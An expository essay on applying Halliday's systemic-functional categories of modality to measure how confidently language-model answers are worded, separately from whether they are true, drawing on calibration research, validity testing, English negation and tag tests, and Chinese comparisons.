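# Can the linguistic categories of modality measure how confidently a language model speaks, apart from whether it is right?

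## What does it mean to measure confidence separately from truth?

In systemic functional linguistics, which M.A.K. Halliday founded in the 1960s, linguists explain grammar by how speakers use it. One part of grammar is modality, which a passage of Halliday and Matthiessen's 2014 grammar, reproduced in *The System Of Modality* (2020), places on "the intermediate ground between positive and negative polarity", or between "is" and "isn't". Speakers use modality when they say "may", "probably" or "I'm certain that" to show how strongly they commit to what they say.

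Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use the same words. Some of their answers are wrong, and a user who cannot check an answer has little to go on except its wording. Researchers therefore want to measure how confidently an answer is worded separately from whether it is right. Halliday's categories seem suited to this because they sort expressions by the speaker's commitment to a claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. Few people have tried them on machine-written text. *Almost Clinical* (2026) applied them to synthetic health records, but most research on models' confidence relies on readers' ratings, percentages that models generate to rate their own confidence, or the models' internal probabilities.

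Six sentences show what it would mean to keep the two questions apart.

| | Plain | With "probably" | With "may" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Canberra is the capital of Australia. | Canberra is probably the capital of Australia. | Canberra may be the capital of Australia. |
| False | Sydney is the capital of Australia. | Sydney is probably the capital of Australia. | Sydney may be the capital of Australia. |

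The truth of the claim changes only down a column, and the wording changes only along a row. "True" and "false" here describe the proposition, the content that remains when "probably" or "may" is removed. Linguists disagree about whether "Sydney may be the capital" is false as a whole sentence.

### Four quantities under one name

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least four things, and the table shows only two of them. The rows differ in truth, which can be checked in an atlas. The columns differ in expressed commitment, which is how strongly the wording presents the proposition as true. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) calls this "decisiveness" and assigns it to each assertion separately, since one answer can mix several degrees. In its example, a model states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician, then adds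 that it thinks he was born in 1961 but isn't sure.

Internal confidence is not in the table because it is a property of the model that produced the sentence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, estimated it in two ways. They measured the probability that a model gave to its chosen option in a multiple-choice question, and they asked the same question ten times and counted how often the most common answer appeared. If a model answers "Sydney" nine times out of ten, its internal confidence by the second measure is 0.9, even though the answer is false.

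Perceived certainty is how sure readers take the writer to be, which is separate from whether they believe the writer. A reader who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can see that "Sydney is the capital" comes from a confident writer and still reject it. Terranova and her co-authors measured perceived certainty by asking native speakers of seven languages to mark the lowest and highest probability that an AI model seemed to give its own answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) measured whether readers believed the answer, and found that people generally take models to be more accurate than they are.

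Two recent findings could both be summarized as "models are badly calibrated", but one compares confidence with truth and the other compares it with the model's internal confidence. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 models to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the models' internal probabilities. Across eight classification tasks, the correlation over individual questions averaged 0.135, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other. If it is almost sure internally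 that Sydney is Australia's capital and says so plainly, its wording matches its internal confidence (faithful calibration), but its answer is wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can fix them. Because Zhang and colleagues studied numerical self-ratings, their result applies to words such as "probably" and "may" only by analogy.

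### Why Halliday gives modality to the speaker

Halliday treats commitment as a thing of its own because of a general theory of what clauses do. Halliday (1970), in *Functional Diversity in Language as Seen from a Consideration of Modality*, illustrates the theory with the sentence "Smith died". The sentence represents an event, and "Jones killed Smith" would represent a different one. It also puts the speaker in the role of giving information and the hearer in the role of receiving it, whereas "did Smith die?" gives them different roles. Finally, its form suits some contexts better than others. "The one who died was Smith" reports the same death but presupposes that the hearer already knows somebody died.

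These were later called the three metafunctions. The ideational metafunction represents the world, the interpersonal one manages the exchange between speaker and listener, and the textual one fits the message to its surroundings. Every ordinary clause does all three at once. In the capitals example, replacing Canberra with Sydney is an ideational change, turning the statement into the question "is Canberra the capital?" is an interpersonal one, and reordering it as "the capital is Canberra" is a textual one.

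Halliday classed "probably" and "may" as interpersonal, along with the question form, because they give the speaker's assessment of the event or state that the clause represents and add nothing to the event or state itself. Through modality, he wrote, the speaker "intrudes, and takes up a position". He supported this with evidence from tense. In "she must have left yesterday", the leaving is past, but the speaker judges that she left at the moment of speaking. "She could swim at four", by contrast, puts the ability itself in the past, so Halliday counted ability as part of the content. The same auxiliary can serve either purpose. "Must" draws a conclusion about someone in "you must be very careless", which is the use that matters for measuring confidence, but it lays down a requirement in "you must be very careful".

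Halliday treated this separation as a matter of degree. In *Options and functions in the English clause*, Halliday (1969) listed "degree of commitment, reservation or certainty" among the interpersonal options, and said that choices depend on one another a good deal within each component and relatively little, "though not none", between components. So his claim is about how the grammar is organised. A speaker of English can combine any of the three wordings with either city. The theory does not predict that speakers will hedge true and false claims equally often, and it would be odd if they did.

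Halliday's definition mentions the speaker's judgement, which is awkward when the speaker is a program. Sharoff (2025), also a systemic linguist, argues in *Form and function* that computers work with the forms of language and have no communicative needs of their own. He cites the chatbot that told a New York Times reporter it loved him, and attributes the declaration to training on texts in which people declared love. By the same reasoning, "I'm certain" in a model's answer need not report any certainty. It is safer to treat expressed commitment as a property of the wording, fixed by the conventions of English, and to study what lies behind it separately.

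### Three senses of "separate"

A measure of commitment can be separate from truth by definition, in practice or statistically. Much confusion comes from treating evidence about one kind of separation as evidence about another.

A category of confidence is separate from truth by definition if its description does not mention whether the claim is true. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a language model that scores sentences from 0 to 1 for assertiveness, defined as how strongly and confidently a statement presents its arguments. The worked examples give 0.689 to a sentence saying that Joris Delle was "probably" born in Épinal and 0.506 to one saying that a claim has about even odds of being true. They give 1.0 to "The answer is 100", even though no question is included and nobody could tell whether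 the answer is right.

To measure confidence separately from truth in practice, a coder must be able to assign the category without knowing the answer. With the names blanked out, "___ may be the capital of ___" still belongs in the column for "may", so a coder who has never heard of Canberra can sort all six sentences. A coder who knows the answer could sort them too but, however the categories are defined, might find "Sydney is probably the capital" slightly weaker than "Canberra is probably the capital" simply because it is wrong.

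Statistical separation is a much stronger demand, since it requires the codes to show no correlation with truth over a large body of answers. A good speaker's answers would not meet it. Suppose someone answers 300 questions, a hundred in each wording, and gets 95 of the plain answers right, 75 of those with "probably" and 40 of those with "may". Plain answers then make up 45 per cent of the 210 correct answers but 6 per cent of the 90 wrong ones. The codes predict error quite well because this speaker hedges when there is reason to.

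Separation in practice means that P(code | wording, truth) = P(code | wording). Once the coder has the wording, the truth of the claim doesn't affect the code. Statistical separation means that P(code | truth) = P(code). The codes for the speaker above satisfy the first equation but not the second, because the speaker's wording is related to truth and the code depends only on the wording. The correlation between code and truth is useful only if the first equation holds. If the coder had given wrong answers lower codes for being wrong, the codes would predict error however the speaker had worded the answers.

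A missing correlation also proves little, because even a well-calibrated speaker's hedges track error only where they vary. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that models not told to express uncertainty write decisively whatever their accuracy or internal confidence, so their wording varies too little to correlate much with anything. Uniform hedging has the same effect. Yona and her co-authors describe a system that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence equals its rate of success, but that confidence cannot be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

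### What a valid measure has to do

Expressed commitment is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that can't be observed directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the two classic checks on a measure of a construct. The measure should correlate with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity), and more strongly than with measures of different things (discriminant validity). Researchers who use language models to measure constructs mostly check only convergent validity. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) examined 50 such measurement tasks and found a check of convergent validity in 38, while other kinds of check were rare. If a model gives claims lower commitment scores because they are false, and human raters do the same, the agreement between them would not reveal the bias.

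Modality codes must meet three requirements. The first is that different coders, or the same coder on different days, give the same sentence the same code. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, show that such agreement can't be taken for granted. They collected 50,000 confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, five for each of 10,000 hedged sentences. They then kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average that careful raters gave for each level of confidence. That left 12,762 ratings, and only 1,622 sentences still had three or more. Some of the loss came from inattentive workers, a few of whom gave 100 to refusals to answer, but the filter cannot separate carelessness from honest disagreement. Sorting sentences into a few grammatical classes should be easier than rating them on a hundred-point scale.

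The codes must also predict perceived certainty. If readers took "probably" and "may" to express the same assurance, the grammatical difference between them would be real but useless for measuring confidence. A code can predict a range of perceived certainty. In Terranova and colleagues' data, the English-speaking raters' lower and upper bounds were 23 percentage points apart on average, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to high-certainty expressions than speakers of the other six languages did. A scale fitted to English readers may therefore fail for speakers of other languages.

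Lastly, the code must stay the same when only the truth of the claim changes. The right test is to replace Canberra with Sydney and keep the rest of the wording fixed. This requirement is a form of discriminant validity, for which *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes the evidence as an absence of correlation with unrelated constructs. That usual test would mislead here because truth and commitment are related in a careful speaker.

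*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of whether people and models can judge a speaker's confidence separately from whether the statement is true. The researchers wrote true and false statements based on 30 easy trivia questions (for instance, that the capital of Peru is Lima). They attributed these to invented speakers who believed them to be "likely", "possible" or another of 14 such expressions. People and models then estimated how probable the speaker thought each statement was. The estimate should depend only on the expression, but the six best models gave estimates 7 points lower on average when the statement was false, and for "possible" the gap reached 49.5 points. People's estimates changed far less. On 400 further science statements, all but one of the models again showed a gap, of between 6 and 17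 points.

A seven-point difference is enough to matter, since the scoring instructions described above put "probably" and "about even" 18 points apart, though on a scale of assertiveness rather than probability. Newer models still have the problem. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested whether models correctly confirm a belief that a speaker has stated. When speakers described themselves as anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent confident, accuracy stayed at 73 per cent or more for both true and false claims. At "100% confident", accuracy fell by 18 to 48 per cent on false claims, depending on the model, and by less than 5 per cent on true ones. The largest drop was therefore on false claims in the strongest wording, which are the cases a study of overconfidence would examine.

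Both studies tested how models read a speaker's stated belief, which is similar to coding modality but not the same task. Their results are still a reason to be careful when a language model does the scoring. In Belem and colleagues' study, seven of the ten models matched the most common human readings better than the average person did when nobody could check the statements, such as that somebody's boss has two pets. This suggests replacing the names in a statement with placeholders, as in "X is probably the capital of Y", so that the truth of the claim can't affect the score.

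## How does systemic functional grammar describe a speaker's degree of certainty?

Systemic linguists describe a language as networks of related choices, several of which a speaker makes at once. The network for modality has four parts. Type is the kind of judgement, such as whether something is likely or whether somebody has to do it. Value is how strong the judgement is, orientation is whose judgement it appears to be, and polarity is whether there is a negative and where it belongs. In "Canberra is probably the capital", the speaker has chosen probability, median value, objective orientation and positive polarity. Replacing "probably" with "certainly" changes only the value.

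### From 144 combinations to twelve

Halliday and Matthiessen recognise four types of modality. Probability and usuality apply to information. *The System Of Modality* glosses probability as "either yes or no", as in "maybe", and usuality as "both yes and no", as in "sometimes". Obligation and inclination apply to actions. Obligation means that somebody wants a person to do something, and inclination means that the person wants to do it.

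The same auxiliary verbs serve all four types, so a coder can't tell the type from the word alone. *What Makes The Re-mapping In Ideational Metaphor Possible* (2020), a collection of passages from Halliday and Matthiessen's 2014 grammar, gives "There can't be many candlestick-makers left" for probability, "It'll change right there in front of your eyes" for usuality, "The roads should pay for themselves" for obligation and "Voters won't pay taxes any more" for inclination. "Must" can express a conclusion, a requirement or insistence. *Modality Indeterminacy* (2016) includes an example from their 1999 book, "she must complain", which has insistence as one reading.

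Four types, four orientations, three values and three polarities give 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. The three polarities are no negative, a negative in the claim ("it's possible that it isn't") and a negative in the modality ("it isn't possible that it is").

English doesn't use all 144 combinations. It has no standard clause like "I think" for presenting usuality or inclination as a personal judgement. Halliday and Matthiessen explain that in these areas "the speaker cannot readily pose as an authority". Their table of examples, reproduced in *Epistemic Modality in English-Medium Artificial Intelligence Research Articles* (Bo and Ma, 2022), also has no clause like "it is likely that" for inclination. Each of these three gaps removes nine combinations, which leaves 117.

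The total also depends on how finely the linguist draws the network. Halliday and Matthiessen put the number of distinctions in this area of English "well into the tens of thousands" in their 2004 edition, quoted in *Modality Variables* (2013). Their 1999 list, given in *Modality* (2016), also includes ability as a type and a variable called immediacy, which separates "can" from "could". They describe modality there as "notoriously fluid and shifting in its categories".

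Studying confidence requires only part of this system. Restricting the type to probability leaves 36 combinations, and also restricting the polarity to positive leaves 12. Asterisks mark the two doubtful cells.

| Orientation | High | Median | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective, explicit | I'm certain Canberra is the capital. | I think Canberra is the capital. | I wouldn't rule out that Canberra is the capital.* |
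| Subjective, implicit | Canberra must be the capital. | Canberra will be the capital.* | Canberra may be the capital. |
| Objective, implicit | Canberra is certainly the capital. | Canberra is probably the capital. | Canberra is possibly the capital. |
| Objective, explicit | It's certain that Canberra is the capital. | It's likely that Canberra is the capital. | It's possible that Canberra is the capital. |

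The "will" in "Canberra will be the capital" is meant to express probability, though the sentence sounds like a forecast. The meaning is clearer in Halliday's "Mary'll know", which a speaker can use to mean that Mary probably knows already. "Should" could fill the same cell, but its value is unsettled. In the table of auxiliaries that Bo and Ma take from Halliday, "should" is median and "ought to" is high. But in 1970 Halliday classed both as "virtually certain", a grade just below "must" that the three-value scheme lacks. A coder who finds "the capital should be Canberra" has to decide which version to follow and record the choice.

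"I wouldn't rule out" favours Canberra only because its two negatives cancel. English seems to have no simple positive verb for this cell. Halliday and Matthiessen's weaker examples of the orientation are "I don't believe" and "I doubt", which both favour the negative answer. "I suppose" sounds weaker than "I think", but it behaves as a median expression when negated, since "I suppose it isn't" and "I don't suppose it is" mean much the same.

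Expressions in one cell aren't perfect synonyms either. Halliday pointed out in 1970 that "surely" doesn't mean the same as "I am sure that", and that "obviously" differs from "it is obvious that". Halliday and Matthiessen also hold that "we only say we are certain when we are not", which would make a bare assertion such as "Canberra is the capital" stronger than anything in the table, including the high column.

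### The negation test for value

Halliday and Matthiessen draw the lines between high, median and low where they do because the three values behave differently when the clause is negative. Halliday showed this with sentences about a gazebo in Greenwich that people attribute to the architect Christopher Wren. Saying it is probable that Wren didn't build the gazebo means the same as saying it isn't probable that he did, and "this gazebo won't have been built by Wren" expresses both. With "possible", moving the negative changes the meaning. Saying it's possible that Wren didn't build it means he may not have built it, whereas saying it isn't possible that he did means he can't have built it.

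| Value | Negative on the claim | Negative on the modality | Effect of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | It's certain that it isn't. | It isn't certain that it is. | Weakens to "possibly it isn't" |
| Median | It's probable that it isn't. | It isn't probable that it is. | None |
| Low | It's possible that it isn't. | It isn't possible that it is. | Strengthens to "certainly it isn't" |

High and low mirror each other, and median mirrors itself, so Halliday and Matthiessen group high and low as "outer" values and set median apart. They state in *Modality Systems* (2017), another extract from their grammar, that an auxiliary, an adverb or both can express all nine combinations of the three values and three polarities.

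Negating an auxiliary can switch its value between low and high. "Can" is low and "can't" is high, while "need" is high and "needn't" is low. A researcher who gave each auxiliary a single score would therefore count "Sydney can't be the capital" as a weak claim, when it is a strong denial. "Unlikely" causes a similar error. "It's unlikely that Sydney is the capital" amounts to "it's likely that it isn't", so its value is median, and the speaker is moderately committed to the denial.

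The equivalence between "it's probable that it isn't" and "it isn't probable that it is" comes from usage and doesn't follow from logic alone. Let P be the probability that a speaker gives to the claim. If "probable" means more than 0.5, the first sentence requires P < 0.5 and the second requires P ≤ 0.5, so they differ only at even odds. If "probable" means more than 0.7, the first requires P < 0.3, while the second, read literally, allows anything up to 0.7. A speaker with no idea either way could then truthfully say the second but not the first. English speakers nevertheless tend to take "I don't think it is" as leaning towards no.

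In *A semiotic approach to grammaticalization*, Davidse, Van linden and Brems (2022) argue that epistemic modality always assigns a positive degree of likelihood to a proposition, which may itself be positive or negative. On their account, "I don't think he did anything wrong" gives some likelihood to his having done nothing wrong, despite the position of "don't". The same account explains why "there's no chance she will cry" matches "there's no doubt she will not cry". Halliday made a similar point in 1970, when he wrote that there is no such thing as a negative probability. A coder therefore has to identify the proposition before judging its truth. For "I don't think Sydney is the capital", the claim to check is that Sydney isn't the capital.

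### Whose judgement it appears to be

"I think Canberra is the capital" and "it's likely that Canberra is the capital" have the same value but differ in orientation. *From explicit to implicit orientation* quotes the linguist Geoff Thompson, who describes orientation as how far the speaker openly accepts responsibility for the attitude. A speaker who says "I think" accepts that responsibility, while "it's likely that" makes the likelihood appear to be a quality of the situation.

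Both expressions are explicit because each gives the judgement its own clause. "May" and "probably" are implicit because they sit inside the clause they qualify. Halliday and Matthiessen class "may" as subjective and "probably" as objective, which is less obvious because neither word mentions a speaker. Their evidence comes from tags, the short questions at the end of English statements. In "he couldn't have meant that, could he?", the tag repeats the modal auxiliary, and the speaker wants the listener to share an estimate. In "surely he didn't mean that, did he?", the tag has no modal, and the speaker wants to know whether he meant it.

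Halliday and Matthiessen also report that a salesperson in a children's bookshop told a customer shopping for a five-year-old, "She'll like fairy tales, does she?" The modal "will" in the statement is missing from the tag. The salesperson was guessing, but the customer knew the child, so it made sense to ask for the fact. Asking "Will she?" would have invited the customer to compare guesses.

This is rather weak evidence for a distinction between "may" and "probably", and Halliday hadn't always drawn it. In 1970 he treated "possibly" and "may" as two ways of expressing the same modality. He attributed the difference between "possibly it was Wren" and "it may have been Wren" to what the speaker makes the starting point of the message. The explicit contrast between "I think" and "it's likely that" is easier to hear, so a coder could reasonably record it while giving less weight to the contrast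 between "may" and "probably".

In *Expressions Of Probability In The Clause* (2020), Halliday and Matthiessen place "in my opinion" and "in all probability" between explicit and implicit, because a prepositional phrase is more than an adverb and less than a clause. Speakers can add words to these phrases that they can't add to an auxiliary. *From explicit to implicit orientation* cites "in my humble opinion", which weakens the claim, and "in my professional opinion", which strengthens it.

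Halliday and Matthiessen observe that explicitly subjective forms can express any value, while most explicitly objective forms express high value. They regard the objective forms as ways of claiming objective certainty for something that is "in fact a matter of opinion". If they are right, a coder who recorded value but not orientation would group "I'm certain that this is the best treatment" with "it's certain that this is the best treatment" and miss that only the first presents an opinion as an opinion.

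### Why "I think" is a grammatical metaphor

Speakers sometimes use a form that usually expresses one meaning to express another. Halliday and Matthiessen call this a grammatical metaphor. For example, "Can you turn off the tape?" has the form of a question about ability, but in a recording they cite, the listener just turned off the tape. They call the more direct form, here "turn off the tape", congruent.

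For probability, the congruent forms are auxiliaries and adverbs, as in "he may be home" and "he's probably home". "I think he's home" is structured as a report of a thought, with "I think" as the main clause and "he's home" as the content of the thought, but the speaker's point is normally that he's home. *Interpersonal vs Ideational Metaphor* (2020) reports that Halliday and Matthiessen describe this change as an upgrade, from a word or group within the clause to a clause of its own. "It's likely that he's home" is upgraded in the same way, with the likelihood in the main clause. Halliday and Matthiessen suggest that speakers do this because they like to give prominence to their own point of view, and the best way is to make it look like the thing they are asserting.

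An English tag question repeats the subject and auxiliary of the statement that the speaker wants confirmed, usually with the polarity reversed. In "I think he's home, isn't he?", the tag repeats "he" and "is", which shows that the claim at issue is still "he's home". The tag "don't I?" would oddly ask the listener to confirm what the speaker thinks. "He's probably home" also takes "isn't he?", because "probably" and "I think" both express how certain the speaker is. In *An Interpersonal Metaphor Of Modality* (2020), Halliday and Matthiessen contrast "I think it's going to rain" with "John thinks it's going to rain". The sentence about John takes the tag "doesn't he?", because it is a statement about what John thinks.

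The tag also shows which clause a negative belongs to. After "I don't think he's home", the natural tag is "is he?". Tags reverse polarity, so the positive tag shows that speakers treat "he's home" as the negative clause, even though "don't" stands next to "think". Taverniers (2004), in *Interpersonal grammatical metaphor as double scoping and double grounding*, lists the tag and this transfer of the negative as the two main criteria for recognising a metaphor of modality. Davidse and her co-authors use another test, in which a listener replies "Really?". In their example "I make no question but the tower had stood", the listener can go on to ask whether the tower had stood, but not whether the speaker makes no question.

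A phrase like "I think" can still be read literally when a speaker uses it to express a degree of certainty. Taverniers repeats an example in which Dr Watson begins "I'm inclined to think" and Sherlock Holmes interrupts with "I should do so". Watson was introducing an opinion, but Holmes answered as though Watson had announced a plan to start thinking. If a model answered "I think Canberra is the capital", a coder would read "I think" metaphorically and record a median-value claim about Canberra.

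The tag is much weaker evidence for treating "it's likely that" the same way. "It's likely that he's home, isn't it?" is ordinary English, and its tag repeats "it" and "is" from the outer clause, while "isn't he?" sounds strained. Halliday and Matthiessen still count the expression as a metaphor because it presents a modal judgement as if it were the main claim. Linguists disagree about whether this kind of objective modality belongs to the proposition.

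The line between reporting a claim and assessing it is also unclear for expressions such as "it is said that" and "it is claimed", which are common in encyclopedic prose. Halliday and Matthiessen note that the line seems to disappear here because the speaker attributes the claim to unnamed others and keeps a distance from it. These expressions have no obvious value, so a coder needs a separate category for them.

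### Coding an answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Sydney is the capital of Australia and when parliament sits. The following answer is invented.

> I don't think Sydney is the capital. It must be Canberra, because the capital must be at least a hundred miles from Sydney. Parliament may possibly have met in Melbourne first. It usually sits from Monday to Thursday, and it's unlikely that it sits in January.

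| Clause | Type | Orientation | Value | Negative | Claim to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't think Sydney is the capital | Probability | Subjective, explicit | Median | On the modality | Sydney isn't the capital |
| It must be Canberra | Probability | Subjective, implicit | High | None | Canberra is the capital |
| the capital must be at least a hundred miles from Sydney | Obligation | Subjective, implicit | High | None | A rule requires this distance |
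| Parliament may possibly have met in Melbourne first | Probability | Implicit, both subjective and objective | Low | None | Parliament met in Melbourne first |
| It usually sits from Monday to Thursday | Usuality | Objective, implicit | Median | None | Most sittings fall on these days |
| it's unlikely that it sits in January | Probability | Objective, explicit | Median | On the modality | Parliament doesn't sit in January |

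In this coding, only four of the six clauses contain a judgement of probability, and their values are median, high, low and median. A program with a list of common hedges would instead find five hedges ("think", "may", "possibly", "usually" and "unlikely") and might rate the answer as very cautious.

The two uses of "must" belong to different types. "It must be Canberra" is a conclusion, which the model's answer supports with a reason. "The capital must be at least a hundred miles from Sydney" reports a legal requirement, and asserts that the requirement exists without marking how probable that is. A list that counted "must" as a booster would count both uses. Similarly, "usually" limits how often parliament sits on those days, but the answer states that frequency without any doubt. If most sittings were at weekends, the clause would be a confident error, even though many people would call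 "usually" a hedge.

Halliday distinguished modal words that reinforce each other from those whose meanings add up. The words in "perhaps he might have built it" reinforce each other, so they express one judgement, and "may possibly" likewise counts as one low-value judgement. In "certainly he might have built it", the speaker insists on a possibility or concedes one, which makes two judgements. Simply counting modal words would miss this difference, because each sentence contains two.

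The first and last clauses differ only in orientation. They have the same type, value and polarity, and in each the claim to check is negative. "I don't think" presents the judgement as the speaker's own, while "it's unlikely that" leaves its source unstated. This difference matters to a researcher studying whether models take responsibility for their doubts, but not to one interested only in strength. The scheme doesn't supply a score for the whole answer. Averaging the four values would assume that the step from low to median equals the step from median to high, which the negation test doesn't support.

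Published coding shows how much depends on which type of modality a coder assigns. Bo and Ma coded the modality in the introductions and discussions of 50 research articles from the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, about 80,000 words. They give "These variation operators must be unbiased" as an example of high-value epistemic modality, but the sentence is followed by an explanation of what being unbiased involves, and it reads more naturally as a requirement on the operators than as a conclusion about them. They also code "our results show that" as explicitly objective and high. Halliday and Matthiessen's examples of that category are clauses such as "it is certain that", so including a verb that reports evidence extends it considerably. Bo and Ma conclude that writers in the field favour explicitly objective modality of high and low value. Since "show that" is a stock phrase in research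 articles, part of that result may come from the decision to include it.

### Orientation in Chinese

All the evidence so far comes from English, and some of it depends on features that other languages lack. Tags separate "may" from "probably" because English has a finite element, an auxiliary that speakers move in questions and repeat in tags. Chinese has no such element, and a speaker can turn a statement into a question by adding a particle at the end, whatever modal word the statement contains.

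*From explicit to implicit orientation* finds that English and Chinese both distinguish explicit from implicit modality. *Wǒ rènwéi tā zài jiā*, "I think he is home", puts the judgement in its own clause, as English does, and *yǒu zhè gè kěnéng*, "there is this possibility", is an explicit objective form. But the paper finds no grounds for separating subjective from objective among the implicit forms in Chinese. It gives the same set of translations for "he may be home" and "he is probably home", with *kěnéng*, *yěxǔ* or *shuōbúdìng* before *zài jiā* ("at home"). Chinese therefore has three orientations instead of four, and nine cells for positive probability instead of twelve.

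The example also raises a problem for value, although the paper deals only with orientation. "May" is low and "probably" is median, yet *kěnéng* translates both. Chinese speakers can mark strength in other ways, such as with *hěn kěnéng*, "very probably". But a coder can't assume that a Chinese word has the same value as its usual English equivalent, and would have to establish the values with tests that work in Chinese.

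The sentence-final particle *ba* may be an exception. In *Tā zài jiā ba*, roughly "he is probably home", it signals the speaker's uncertainty, so it looks like an implicit subjective form. *From explicit to implicit orientation* rejects this analysis because *ba* isn't part of a regular system as English auxiliaries are. *Shuōbúdìng*, whose parts mean "say", "not" and "firm", would be hard to classify in a word list for a different reason. It can be a main verb meaning "not be sure", as in a sentence about when the speakers should leave, or an adverb meaning "probably", as in one about the speakers becoming friends.

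The paper also examined 150 English expressions in a corpus of matched English and Chinese texts, with 50 instances each of "I think", "in my opinion" and "perhaps". "I think" matched an explicit form in Chinese in 88 per cent of cases and had no counterpart in 4 per cent. "In my opinion" matched a full clause in 84 per cent, which suggests that the halfway forms are closer to explicit modality than to implicit. "Perhaps" had no counterpart in 24 per cent, which the paper takes as a sign that translators often overlook implicit modality. But some of the examples look like Chinese political writing translated into English, and in those the translator would have added "perhaps" to a text that had no such word. Whether translators drop such words or add them, a researcher who codes a translated answer may be measuring the translator's caution.

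## Does the grammar really keep commitment outside the proposition?

To code "Canberra is probably the capital", a researcher removes "probably", checks the remaining claim in an atlas and records the strength of the word separately. Halliday held that English grammar justifies this step, because words for probability behave differently from words that describe the world. Many semanticists disagree. They think "Canberra may be the capital" has its own truth conditions, so a hedged answer could be true even when it names the wrong city.

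### Halliday's line between probability and ability

When "can" means "is able to" and "will" means "is willing to", "Jones can drive" and "Jones will drive" are statements about Jones. Halliday called such meanings "conditions on the process" and treated them as part of the clause's content. Speakers can put them in the past, as in "she could swim at four", whereas a judgement of probability belongs to the moment of speaking.

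Halliday tested this difference with an example about whether Wren built a gazebo. One can say it was certain Wren had built it until somebody found the title deeds, but "must have built it" and "certainly" don't work with the same "until" clause. Halliday concluded that "it was certain" has "become objectified" and no longer counts as modality. So one of his own expressions of probability becomes part of the content when its tense changes.

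He also accepted that the two kinds of meaning can blend. In "he could have escaped if he'd tried", the speaker may mean that an escape was possible or that the man was able to escape, and the listener needn't choose. The difference is clearer in "aspirin can cause stomach bleeding". Here "can" means "is capable of", so the sentence is a firm statement about aspirin, and a program that counted "can" as a hedge would misclassify it.

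### Lyons's objection

The linguist John Lyons argued in 1977 that even probability can be part of what a speaker reports. Rett, in *On Modal Subjectivity*, quotes his example, "Alfred may be unmarried". A speaker who knows little about Alfred could use it to express uncertainty, and could add "but I doubt it". But suppose Alfred belongs to a community of ninety people, and the speaker knows that thirty of them are unmarried but not which thirty. The speaker can then report a one-in-three possibility as a fact. Lyons compared this speaker to a gambler, whose faith in a roulette number may have nothing to do with the odds. An irrational speaker could likewise feel sure that Alfred is married and still report the possibility correctly.

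Lyons explained the two readings with three components of an utterance, which he took from the philosopher R. M. Hare. The phrastic is the content, the neustic presents the content as true, and the tropic is the speaker's act of saying so. *Subjective and objective modality* (Verstraete 2001) sets out where Lyons put "may" in each reading.

| | Tropic ("I say so") | Neustic ("it is so") | Phrastic |
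|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred is unmarried | Full | Full | Alfred is unmarried |
| Subjective "may" | Weakened | Full | Alfred is unmarried |
| Objective "may" | Full | Weakened | Alfred is unmarried |

The phrastic is the same in every row, so a coder can always find the claim to check. The readings differ in what the speaker asserts. On the objective reading, the speaker fully asserts a possibility. Lyons thought that on the subjective reading the speaker isn't really telling the listener anything, and that the utterance is closer to a question. He added that speakers don't draw the distinction sharply in everyday use, which is a problem for anyone who wants to code it.

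### Verstraete's reply

By 2001 linguists broadly agreed that subjective modality involves the speaker and objective modality doesn't, but Verstraete found four incompatible accounts of which auxiliaries express which kind. Halliday made probability always subjective, while Lyons allowed both kinds. Verstraete instead asked what a speaker does by using the word. Someone who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying it. He argued that someone who says "she must have left" likewise takes on a commitment by saying it, whereas someone who says "she can swim" describes a skill she already has. He called the first kind of modal performative and used the distinction to explain three grammatical tests.

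The first concerns tense. Speakers can take on a commitment only at the time of speaking, so a performative modal has no past tense of its own. "Wouldn't" can describe a past refusal, as in "he wouldn't appoint anyone", but "might" in "she might be coming to Clare's party" is just a more tentative "may". In "they said they might be back late", "might" is in the past tense because the speech is reported.

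In questions, a performative modal passes the commitment to the listener. "Might this be used as the first line of treatment of cancer?" asks for the listener's own estimate, while "Must brake shoes always be renewed in sets of four?" just asks whether the rule exists. Lyons had claimed that subjective modality can't occur in questions, but an Austrian newspaper report cited in *Constraining the Identification of Epistemic Judges Across Different Syntactic Categories* (Maché, 2021) is evidence for Verstraete's view. A judge asks a woman, using the German modal verb *kann*, who could have thrown something into her glass, and she replies, "I think it was this friend". The judge leaves the estimate to her, and she gives it with an "I think".

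The third test uses conditionals. "If" suspends the speaker's commitment, so a performative modal after "if" should sound like an echo of someone else's opinion. In one of Verstraete's examples, a sceptical reader asks why anyone should state the theme of a story "if those themes may be hard to sum up". The reader is repeating a concession to argue against it. "If he can recapture his form" echoes no one, because "can" describes a player's ability.

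Verstraete concluded, as Halliday had, that auxiliaries expressing probability are always subjective. The thirty unmarried people might matter to the logic of the speaker's argument, but "may" behaves the same whether or not the speaker knows about them.

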